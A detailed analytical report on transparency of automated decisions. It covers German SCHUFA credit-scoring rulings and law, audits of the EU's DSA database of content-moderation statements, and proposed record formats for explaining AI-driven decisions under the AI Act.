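The table also doesn't show how many points a lender requires. The woman may learn that she has 650 points and still not know whether the bank refused her because it required 700 or because of her income. Under the CJEU's 2023 ruling, her right to an explanation can depend on which reason it was.

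### The rulings of 21 October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dealt with this difficulty in four cases about the old score, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), SCHUFA sent them letters with tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred them to the internet for further information.

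The regional courts dismissed their claims. In 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ruled partly in their favour and ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the most important criteria, among other things. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of these judgments that went against SCHUFA, because the Dresden judges hadn't established whether the scores had been decisive for any contract. The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies only if they were. Austria's highest administrative court had imposed much the same condition in the 2025 and 2026 cases.

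Claimants have to prove that a score was decisive, but the German judges made this easier by granting them "erhebliche Erleichterungen" (considerable relief), as quoted in dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). A claimant only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the company based its decision largely on the score.

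Suppose SCHUFA sent a woman's score to a bank on a Monday and the bank refused her a loan on the Wednesday. The free copy of her data lists scores that SCHUFA has recently sent, so she can use it to prove that the bank received hers. She can prove the refusal with the bank's letter, and she needs no internal documents from the bank. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out, perhaps by showing that the bank refused her because she had no regular income. It would probably need the bank's help, so the burden falls on the company that has a business relationship with the bank.

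The presumption doesn't help people who want to understand their score before they apply for anything. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts") criticises the court for this, arguing that a person would have to be refused a loan or a flat before she could find out that a wrong entry was lowering her score. The objection is sound about the weighting, but she could still find the entry itself, because the general right to see stored data doesn't depend on a refusal.

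SCHUFA no longer has to comply with the Dresden orders, and it welcomed the outcome as a confirmation of its practice. But Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice found the 2023 letters didn't explain the calculation adequately. If the claimants can show that a score harmed them, SCHUFA will have to tell them more. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf* reports that the Dresden court must also decide the scope of the right to information, so German case law doesn't yet settle whether the GDPR entitles people to the weights.

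### The scoring law and the remaining old scores

Section 37a, a new part of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, has made that question less important for credit scores since 20 November 2026. It requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations transparently, and Reuters reports that people don't have to show that a score harmed them. A previous government proposed such a section in 2024, but its coalition ended before parliament passed it. The law implementing the EU's new consumer credit directive introduced the current version.

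The section also limits what may go into a score. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a company press release, lists the banned data, including a person's name, age and sex, health data, information from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. The data a scoring firm does use must be demonstrably relevant according to a recognised statistical method. Supervisors therefore have a basis for asking SCHUFA why it chose its weights, which customers can't tell from the table.

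The ban on address data could affect the new score. The law doesn't expressly say whether the time a person has lived at an address counts as address data, so authorities and courts will have to decide. It could be argued that the ban is meant to stop lenders judging people by their neighbourhood, which SCHUFA's criterion doesn't do, but the wording is broad enough to support the opposite view. If SCHUFA had to drop the criterion without replacing it, the woman in the example would lose 6 points and a neighbour who had lived there for twenty years would lose 94.

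SCHUFA will go on supplying some of its old scores, for particular industries and individual clients, until the end of 2028 at the latest. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new rules* (2026), which relays a report by Der Spiegel, sets out what SCHUFA is adding to the free data copy for old scores it calculates from 20 November:

- the scores it gave to companies over the past 12 months
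- the data it used
- the criteria with the greatest weight
- an indicator of how well the score predicts

This is far more than the 2023 letters contained, and the points table for the new score doesn't include the last item. But a list of the most heavily weighted criteria, like an American refusal notice, doesn't include the numbers a person would need to check it.

During the changeover, a customer may therefore add up her points correctly and get a number the lender never saw. Old scores can't be converted into new ones either. According to Mondaq, a former score of 98.5% doesn't correspond to 985 points. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal should first ask the lender which SCHUFA score it received, then compare the answer with the entry in her data copy.

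## The EU database of content moderation decisions

The EU publishes online platforms' moderation decisions in a public database, whereas SCHUFA's points table lets a person check her own score. A platform generally has to file a record whenever it removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account. Every platform uses the same format, so outsiders can compare billions of these records, but they can't see the posts.

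### The duty to give reasons

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, contains two duties. Under Article 17, a firm that hosts other people's content must send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" if it restricts her content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the firm's terms. The statement has to cover:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
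- the facts the firm relied on
- whether the firm used automated means
- the law or contract term, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send their statements to a database run by the European Commission, without undue delay and without personal data. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, began sending them in September 2023. The duty has applied to other platforms since February 2024.

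*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records should preserve, calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. The DSA requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that no benchmark exists for this, so platforms decide how much detail to give.

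### One record

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields. The record below is invented, but its entries for the rule and the facts are standard texts that TikTok used in November 2023, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024).

| Field | Entry | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Content removed | Yes |
| Territory | All EU countries | Yes |
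| Ground | Breach of terms and conditions (the alternative is illegal content) | Yes |
| Rule | "Harassment and Bullying" | Yes, up to 500 characters |
| Why the content breaks the rule | "The video contains harassment" | Yes, up to 2,000 characters |
| Facts relied on | "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" | Yes, up to 5,000 characters |
| Category | Cyber violence | Yes |
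| Keywords | Blank | No |
| Type of content | Video | Yes |
| Language of content | Blank | No |
| Posted / restricted | 3 September 2026 / 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Source | Platform's own initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Platform's reference | A unique code | Yes |

Article 17 requires the statement to include the user's options for challenging the decision, but the format has no field for them. Kaushal and colleagues noticed this gap in the first version, and it remains.

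In early September 2026, the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, roughly 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total depends heavily on a few firms. In the database's first 100 days, Google Shopping alone submitted 68% of the 1.49 billion statements, so a change in how one firm reports could change the total more than any real change in moderation.

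### The first audits

The figure for Google Shopping comes from *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), which analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in those 100 days. The paper compared the statements with the transparency reports that the DSA also requires, which give each platform's totals for a longer period. The periods overlapped only partly, but some differences were far too large for that to explain.

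| Platform | Statements in the database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automation at all | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| TikTok | 95% automated | 45% of removals automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removals automatic |

X also labelled 99.8% of the content it restricted as synthetic media, a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. It reported always acting on the day a user posted the content, without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues considered very implausible.

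X filed 466,000 statements in 100 days, while its report listed about 2 million actions in 54 days. Under-reporting may not account for the whole gap, because Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, and 95% of X's actions against accounts concerned platform manipulation and spam. The exemption may cover many of those actions, but it can't explain the claims about automation.

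Other contradictions may come from different readings of the form. Snapchat reported hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority under the DSA, before any authority had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people check the accuracy of its automated tools, and may have counted this as partial automation. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading because nobody intervenes in the individual decision.

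Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from a shorter period, ten days in November 2023, but included shops, app stores and travel sites. In 99.8% of the statements, the platform cited its own terms instead of the law. Some of that content may also have broken the law. Amazon, for example, filed breaches of German packaging law as breaches of its terms.

The free-text fields contained little about individual cases. Google Shopping described the facts in 99.5% of its statements with one standard text, which listed the kinds of information it might consider, such as product data and account history. TikTok used the sentence in the record above in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram used just two texts, which stated only that the content or the account had violated the terms of use. The optional field for a link to the relevant rule or law was empty 99.9% of the time.

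AliExpress, an online marketplace, was the exception. It gave sellers specific reasons, such as that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. This shows that a large platform can file specific reasons in bulk, though a wrong brand name is easier to describe than harassment. Most of the explanations were in Chinese, which made them less useful to European readers.

### New categories in 2025

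On 1 July 2025, the Commission changed the format to match new templates for the transparency reports. The format now has 16 categories instead of 14. The Commission added four, including consumer information and cyber violence, and dropped "pornography or sexualized content" and "non-consensual behaviour". The catch-all category "scope of platform service" became "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

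Records filed before the form changed keep their old labels, so comparing categories across that date is risky. Pornography was Pinterest's most common category in 2023. Pinterest now has to file such posts under another heading, so an increase under that heading could reflect the new form rather than a change in what people post. Optional keywords such as "adult sexual material" would help identify these posts, but platforms can leave them blank.

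The renamed catch-all was the most common category in the Commission's September 2026 count. Platforms may choose it because it commits them to very little, but Ranucci and colleagues argue that the format is partly to blame. The catch-all's keywords include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. A post that breaks a platform's rule against violence also breaks its terms, so both categories apply, and the format doesn't specify which to use. It also has no category for cases such as a seller failing an identity check.

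They also had a language model assign passages from the terms of 31 large services to the categories. It chose the catch-all most often, for 21.4% of its assignments. This is weak evidence, because only about 30% of the model's assignments to the specific categories matched those of the one person who checked a sample. The overlap in the keywords is better evidence, since anyone can see it in the documentation.

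Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements cite the platform's terms as the ground. The paper also mistakes this figure for the share that use the catch-all category. Ground and category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms and still select "violence" as the category.

### The same contradictions two years later

The new templates made it possible to compare the database and the reports by computer. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) did so for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. The table shows how many actions six of those platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should roughly agree.

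| Platform | Database | Own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Part of Snapchat's gap may come from categorising actions differently in the database and in its report. It filed almost 1.8 million statements as responses to notices of illegal content, but listed fewer than 3,000 such actions in its report. Moving all of those statements to the other category would still leave most of the gap, because Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements in total.

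X was still filing statements only for illegal content, labelling almost all of it as synthetic media and reporting practically no automation. It filed no statements on 52 days, and the median delay between its decisions and statements was 31 days. LinkedIn typically filed on the same day. Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions.

The database can't catch errors like these on its own. It rejects a statement with an empty required field or with "maybe" in the automation field, but it accepts "not automated" from a platform whose own report describes automated removals.

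Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the mismatches which source is right. The platform may have made a mistake, counted differently or used separate teams for the two tasks. They also can't detect actions missing from both sources. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes adding the platforms' internal data to the comparison, but outside researchers usually lack access to it.

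Even so, the common format has made the contradictions visible. An outsider could not tell from a single statement that X's claim of synthetic media was suspicious, but can see that nearly all of X's statements contain it and other platforms' statements rarely do. The format also allows comparisons by country. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Outsiders cannot compare American refusal notices in this way, because lenders send them only to the applicants.

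### A rule without the signals

Suppose two people post videos containing the same insult. One is harassing somebody, while the other is reading out a message she received to complain about it. A classifier, a model that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, might flag both because of the insult. Both records could look exactly like the one above.

An auditor who reads the two records can't tell that one removal was probably a mistake, because the database doesn't contain the videos. The woman who complained knows what she posted, but not whether the classifier reacted to the spoken words, the caption or her account's history. The rule she supposedly broke is "Harassment and Bullying", but to contest the decision effectively, she would also need to know what in her video the platform took for harassment.

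The two fields on automation don't record the classifier, its version or the score that triggered the removal. The database also has no field for attributions, unlike some formats that researchers have proposed for other automated decisions. A supervisor could use the platform's reference code to request the original case, if the platform had kept it.

The records also don't show how often a platform is wrong. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. He calls for measuring precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches.

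The largest platforms' reports for late 2025 include such figures, but outsiders can't verify them. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for users' content. The second figure would mean that its systems caught only 15 of every 10,000 posts that broke the rules, so YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently. If so, neither is much use without the method. The template requires the figures by language, because a classifier may work well in German and badly in Maltese, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

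### The case against fuller disclosure

A platform can object that spammers would benefit most from knowing which signals its classifier uses. If the platform disclosed that a certain type of link triggers removal, spammers would switch to another type. As with credit scores, this objection is strongest for incidental signals, like the age of an account. It is less convincing for harassment, where telling a user that an insult she quoted triggered the removal would mainly help her appeal or rephrase. The objection also doesn't apply to confidential disclosure to a supervisor.

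Privacy is a stronger reason to keep the posts out of a public database. A removed post may contain an intimate picture or somebody's home address, and publishing it again would repeat the harm. Auditors could examine the posts in a secure setting instead. They wouldn't need many. If 100 of 1,000 randomly selected removals were mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about two percentage points.

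Article 40 of the DSA already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but Ranucci and colleagues say access has been unreliable. *Seeing in the dark* argues for broad access, partly because researchers who have been refused data on privacy or confidentiality grounds may not know enough about a platform's data to ask for exactly what they need.

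The remaining objection is the work involved. At 21 million statements a day, nobody could write each explanation by hand, and even a small addition to the format means work for hundreds of platforms. But some useful details would be easy to add. Large platforms can usually detect the language of a post, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that these platforms left the language field blank in 2023 simply because it was optional. A classifier's version and score are also available at the time of the decision, so a platform would only have to store them. Attributions would take more computation because they require extra model runs, but a platform could limit them to decisions that users appeal and a random sample for auditors.

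## Formats proposed for recording an automated decision

The EU's moderation database records each decision in a fixed form, but the form has no field for the signals behind the decision. Lending, hiring and the other uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk have no fixed form. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires firms to keep logs and explain decisions but doesn't specify what the record of one decision must contain. In 2026, researchers published four proposals that would each fill part of this gap.

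### Three duties in the AI Act

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically. Article 13 requires them to give deployers instructions for use. In the 2024 text, these include, where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret the output, and a description of how to collect and read the logs. Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right also covers decisions that staff base on the system's output.

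Suppose a bank buys its credit model from a vendor and refuses an applicant. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that Article 86 requires only the bank to give her an explanation, even though the vendor is the one who knows how the model works. The bank can pass on only what it learns from the vendor's instructions, the logs and its contract.

The logs may not help much to explain a decision, because Article 12 ties their level of detail to three purposes: spotting risks, monitoring the system after its release, and letting deployers monitor its operation. A log showing when the application arrived, when the model ran and when the bank refused could serve all three without showing what led to the refusal. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

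Readers disagree about how much Article 86 requires the bank to explain. Mahale reads it as covering where the output entered the bank's procedure and what the decision was based on, but not how the model produced the output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the right means the same in the AI Act as in the GDPR. If so, the bank would have to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the applicant's data, which it could hardly do without the vendor's help.

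### What applies after the July 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

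The first two dates apply to systems in areas the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The amendments didn't change Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, places that article in Chapter IX, and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation while nobody has to keep the record that could support one.

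The right to an explanation under Article 86 may be weaker than that. The same amending regulation rewrote Article 111, which now exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies in December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators, so read literally, the exemption covers banks using any of today's credit models, and no bank owes an explanation under Article 86 yet. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk have also been postponed. An applicant can argue that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court decides, she is safer relying on the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

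### What the standards contain

A firm that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duties in the Act, once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Mahale found no such reference as of September 2026. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies doesn't settle what logs should contain, because it asks them to cover all the elements of Article 12, which leaves the content open. A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment until 20 August 2026. It may contain specific fields, but drafts at this stage aren't public.

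The international standard ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes methods of explaining AI systems and matches them to what different groups of people want from an explanation. IEEE 2894, a guide, classifies explanation techniques and discusses where to use them and how to evaluate them. Neither specifies the fields that a record of a single decision should contain. IEEE P2976, a draft project, comes closer because its plan includes a machine-readable schema and requirements that a system must meet to count as explainable. However, it deals with designing systems more than recording decisions.

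### A checklist for attributions

A lender that writes "SHAP" in its records has left out most of what a reader needs to interpret the numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices, though not every method involves all five:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a factor to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
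- the path from the baseline to the case, for methods that follow the model's output along the way
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered cases a method such as LIME tries out
- the conservation rule, which governs how a method passes credit back through the layers of a neural network

Their ten-item checklist asks anyone who reports attributions to state these assumptions.

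The first choice can determine whether a factor appears in the explanation. Suppose a model ignores postcodes and predicts a 20% risk of default for applicants with a late payment and 4% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a late payment, so the average prediction is 12%. In one district, 80% of applicants have a late payment. The lender wants to explain to an applicant from that district, who has a late payment, why her predicted risk is 8 percentage points above the overall average.

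| Factor | Absent factors take random values from all applicants | Absent factors take values typical of people who share the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Postcode | 0 | 2.4 |

The postcode scores zero in the first column because the model doesn't use it. In the second column, the expected result given the postcode alone is 16.8%, which is 4.8 points above the average. The postcode therefore adds 4.8 points if it comes first and nothing if the late payment comes first, an average of 2.4 points over the two orders. Both columns contain valid Shapley values, and each adds up to 8. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the factors are independent of one another.

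A US lender that used the second definition could name the postcode as a reason for refusal without having scored it, although its notice must describe factors it actually scored. An examiner could spot this risk if the record included a line stating which definition was used. The line would also reveal when staff don't know what their tool calculates, because they wouldn't be able to fill it in.

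Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for research papers and mapped it to the 105 works in their survey. That mapping can't show whether the answers help someone reviewing a refusal. A reader can tell from the answers alone whether two sets of attributions are comparable, but needs access to the model to recalculate them.

### Signed packets and a published causal graph

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) aims to stop firms from choosing a convenient explanation after a decision is made. Before using a model, a lender would publish a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each factor to those it influences. The lender would mark each path from a protected characteristic, such as gender, to the decision as allowed or forbidden. For example, it might allow gender to affect the decision through debt but not directly.

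For every decision, the lender then creates a packet with these fields:

- the inputs and the prediction
- attributions for each causal path
- a text on how the decision would have turned out if the protected characteristic had been different
- the model's identifier and the version of the lending policy
- a hash of the graph
- the time and the lender's digital signature

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. To make tampering with the collection detectable, the lender builds a Merkle tree: it hashes each packet, then hashes the fingerprints in groups of 32, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. It signs the root and links it to the previous one. If anyone later edits a packet, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint derived from it, including the root, which no longer matches the signed copy.

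To confirm that a packet belongs to a batch of 10,000, an auditor needs the neighbouring hashes at each of three levels. With groups of 32, that is about 70 hashes, or some two kilobytes, so the check still needs few resources. Kareem and Çeliktaş give the figure as three hashes, but that seems to be the number of levels.

The log does not prevent the lender from altering an old packet, because the lender holds the signing key and could rebuild the tree and sign every later root again. Kareem and Çeliktaş exclude this case by assuming an honest issuer. A simple remedy would be to send each root to a supervisor the same day, so that the supervisor could compare it with whatever the lender produces later. A missing packet is harder to detect, because an auditor would have to compare the log with something else, such as the refusal letters that applicants received.

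Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the approach on 10,000 invented applicants, whose overall characteristics matched statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They built four versions of the data and calculated each one's "Causal Harm Rate", the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed only along the forbidden paths.

| Version of the data | Men approved | Women approved | Harm rate |
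|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 32.1% | 25.5% | 1.2% |
| Gender acts only through allowed factors | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 43.0% |
| Penalty for people over 55, as a stand-in for gender | 30.6% | 20.9% | 38.6% |

The third row shows the method working as intended. The fourth is hard to explain because age doesn't depend on gender in the published setup, so changing a person's gender shouldn't affect a penalty for age.

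The main weakness is that the lender draws the graph. In another test, on the data with the direct penalty, deleting the arrow from gender to the decision reduced the harm rate from 43.0% to 1.2%. A lender that leaves out this arrow, by mistake or on purpose, will therefore produce correctly signed packets that show almost no discrimination. Publishing the graph in advance at least gives outsiders a chance to notice that the arrow is missing.

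Kareem and Çeliktaş also used a public set of 1,000 German credit records. They found a harm rate of 20.4%, while the usual comparison between groups showed a gap of 8.7 points, and concluded that the usual measures understate the harm. But they started from a graph that included the forbidden arrow, so the result can't establish that the arrow belongs there. The two figures also measure different things, since the harm rate counts changed decisions and the usual comparison uses group averages.

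The reported speeds contradict each other. A single thread supposedly creates 10,000 packets in 122 milliseconds, or about 82,000 a second, while 32 parallel workers create only 4,120 a second. Even the lower rate would be ample for most lenders.

### Tracing the steps of an agent

A decision may also come from an agent, a system in which a language model takes several steps, such as fetching a credit file, calling a calculator and writing a recommendation. Mahale lists twelve things a provider would have to record for anyone to work out which step determined the result, and sorts them into levels.

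| Level | What a reader can do | What the provider records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whatever the provider's own log allows | Only what the AI Act requires |
| 1 | Put the steps behind one decision in order | An identifier and number for each step; its type; its inputs and outputs; the fixed rule that produced the final decision |
| 2 | Rerun the decision with one step changed | The source of randomness; the model's probabilities at each choice; the exact software and hardware; which tools are safe to run again; outside data as the agent read it |
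| 3 | Contest a claim about which step mattered | Logs kept as long as the documentation; a way to join logs held by different firms; effects with their signs, and a count of cases where a measure was undefined |

Most monitoring tools already reach level 1, according to Mahale. Moving to level 2 matters most, and Mahale uses a simulated chain of four steps, each of which chooses 0 or 1, to show why. The second step, a retrieval, directly supplies half of the result. The fourth, a tool call, supplies the other half and copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The first and third steps have no influence. In one run, the result is 1. Mahale measures a step's effect by redrawing that step at random and checking how the average result changes.

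| Step | Effect if later steps choose afresh | Effect if later steps reuse their original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| First (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps are resampled, resampling the useless first step also resamples the retrieval, so both steps get the same score. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain. Reusing the original randomness gives them different scores, but only a provider that recorded the randomness can do this.

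Even then, a zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval, so the result stays at 0.5 whichever value the retrieval takes. The retrieval then scores zero, although it directly determines half of the result. A reader who has the recorded randomness can recognise such runs.

Mahale compared this measure with an existing rule by Jaineet Shah, which selects the last step that still had a detectable effect. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule always picked the tool call, while Mahale's measure picked the retrieval 52 times. Shah's rule finds where the result became fixed, whereas Mahale's measure finds the step whose own choice made the difference. A provider that names "the decisive step" therefore has to state which of the two it means.

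A saved prompt is also not enough to reproduce a language model's output. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The texts differed because the servers grouped requests differently as load changed. The list therefore includes the exact software and hardware.

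Mahale also designed an experiment to find out whether ordinary monitoring data identifies the steps that caused a decision. It would compare each step's measured effect with three signals from existing tools: how long the step took, how much text it produced, and whether it was a final action. The experiment needed a live system in a regulated field, and none was available. Mahale published the hypotheses, statistical model and exclusion rules but didn't run the experiment. The case for the specification therefore rests on mathematics and simulated chains, and no provider has tried to meet the specification.

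### What makes a decision record sufficient

The other three proposals concentrate on the calculation. *Record Sufficiency* covers the decision around it. Under its definition, a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. From these uses, the paper derives ten questions that a record must answer:

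1. What did somebody claim or request, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
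10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?

The paper links these questions to an existing data format by the same author and defines four automatic checks. The first tests whether the record has the required structure, the second whether it has the fields its domain requires, and the third whether the answers are empty. The fourth detects contradictions, such as evidence dated after the decision. It also flags records created more than 24 hours after the decision, since reasons recorded that late may be rationalisations.

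The checks were tested on copies of three invented records containing 164 planted defects. The structural check, the only one the existing format includes, caught the 51 defects in which a required section was missing and none of the other 113. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the reasons and the route of challenge were all blank. The additional checks caught all the remaining defects, but this was bound to happen because the same person designed both the checks and the defects.

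Two further records are more informative because they pass all four checks. In the first, people who labelled an item for a dataset had disagreed, and the author rewrote the record to show a unanimous decision. A reader could discover this only from a log kept by someone other than the decision-maker. The second record accurately documents a mistake. A rule about changes to clinical trials applies only after a trial has begun enrolling patients, but the system applied it to an earlier change. The record contains the rule, the date of the change and the date enrolment began, so an attentive reader can find the error and knows where to object.

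The only real records in the paper are 25 statements from the EU's moderation database, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades, so the exact count is uncertain. Nobody has yet tested whether people who receive a sufficient record find more errors than people who receive an ordinary one.

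### One refused loan as a record

The record below is an invented example using the applicant with high debt and a late payment, for whom the model predicts a 20% risk. The last column shows which proposal each field comes from: the attribution checklist, the signed packet, the traceability specification or the sufficiency questions.

| Field | Entry | Asked for by |
|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Whether to grant the applicant a loan of €8,000 | Sufficiency |
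| Why it was open | Nobody knows whether she will repay | Sufficiency |
| Inputs and sources | High debt (application form, 2 November 2026); one late payment (credit bureau, read on 2 November 2026 at 10:14) | Packet (values only), traceability, sufficiency |
| Model version | Credit model 3.2, with the software and hardware it ran on | Packet (model only), traceability |
| Model output | 20% predicted risk of default | Packet, traceability |
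| Attribution method | Exact Shapley values in percentage points; absent factors take the baseline's values | Checklist |
| Baseline | Low debt and no late payment, with a predicted risk of 5% | Checklist |
| Attributions | Late payment 8.5 points; debt 6.5 points | Packet (by causal path) |
| Causal graph | Hash of version 4 | Packet |
| Rule outside the model | Refuse if the risk is above 10% (lending policy, version 12) | Packet (version only), traceability, sufficiency |
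| Human involvement | None before the refusal | Sufficiency |
| Result | Refused, for this application only | Traceability, sufficiency |
| Reason given | "Late payment on file; high level of debt" | Sufficiency (as the grounds for the decision) |
| What it does not establish | That she will default, or that other lenders should refuse her | Sufficiency |
| What it depends on | The bureau's entry being correct | Sufficiency |
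| Whether it can be repeated | Yes, with model 3.2 and the inputs above | Traceability, sufficiency |
| Route of challenge | The lender's review team; the bureau for a wrong entry | Sufficiency |
| Time and signature | 2 November 2026, 10:15; signed by the lender | Packet, sufficiency (time only) |

The checklist and the sufficiency questions hardly overlap. A lender that followed only the checklist could document its Shapley values perfectly and still omit the 10% limit. If it answered only the sufficiency questions, it could explain the refusal clearly without revealing what it had compared the applicant with.

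The applicant could use several of these fields without technical help. She could see that the late payment came from the bureau, look it up in her own file and learn whom to contact if it was wrong. The lender should also record the model's predictions of 9% without the late payment and 11% without the high debt, so that a reader could recalculate the attributions from the record alone.

### Cost and longer storage

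A record like this takes up a few kilobytes, so a million refusals would need a few gigabytes. The main expense is designing the fields and connecting them to the lender's systems. Records for agents can be much larger because Mahale's list includes the model's probabilities at each choice. If a language model picks each word fragment from 100,000 candidates, storing the probabilities for a text of 1,000 fragments takes 200 megabytes at two bytes each. A provider could store only a summary, or leave this item out and accept wider margins of error. Recording the source of randomness adds almost no expense if the provider plans for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. These are Mahale's judgements and have not been measured.

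Political concern about compliance costs may matter more than storage. The amending regulation gives a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for its changes, so the EU is unlikely to require firms to fill in many more fields soon.

A second objection is that detailed records mean keeping personal data for longer. The AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, though banks keep their logs under financial-services rules. Mahale wants logs kept for ten years too. That would help someone like CK, whose dispute with D&B lasted more than five years. But the GDPR requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, and ten years of full credit files would attract thieves. Mahale acknowledges this conflict but doesn't analyse it.

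Hashes are only a partial solution. A lender can delete a packet and keep its hash in the log, which leaves the log intact, but the applicant can no longer check the decision because the hash alone can't be used to explain it. If the packet contained few possible values, someone could also guess them by hashing every combination, unless the lender had added a secret random number before hashing. A shorter retention period tied to the time limit for legal claims seems easier to defend than ten years for everyone.

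### False precision and tidy errors

A figure such as 8.5 points depends on the baseline and the value function, although it looks like a measurement. Specialists can see this if the record names the method, but the applicant probably can't. The lender could calculate the attributions with two or three reasonable baselines and record the range. If the main reason changed between baselines, the record should show that too.

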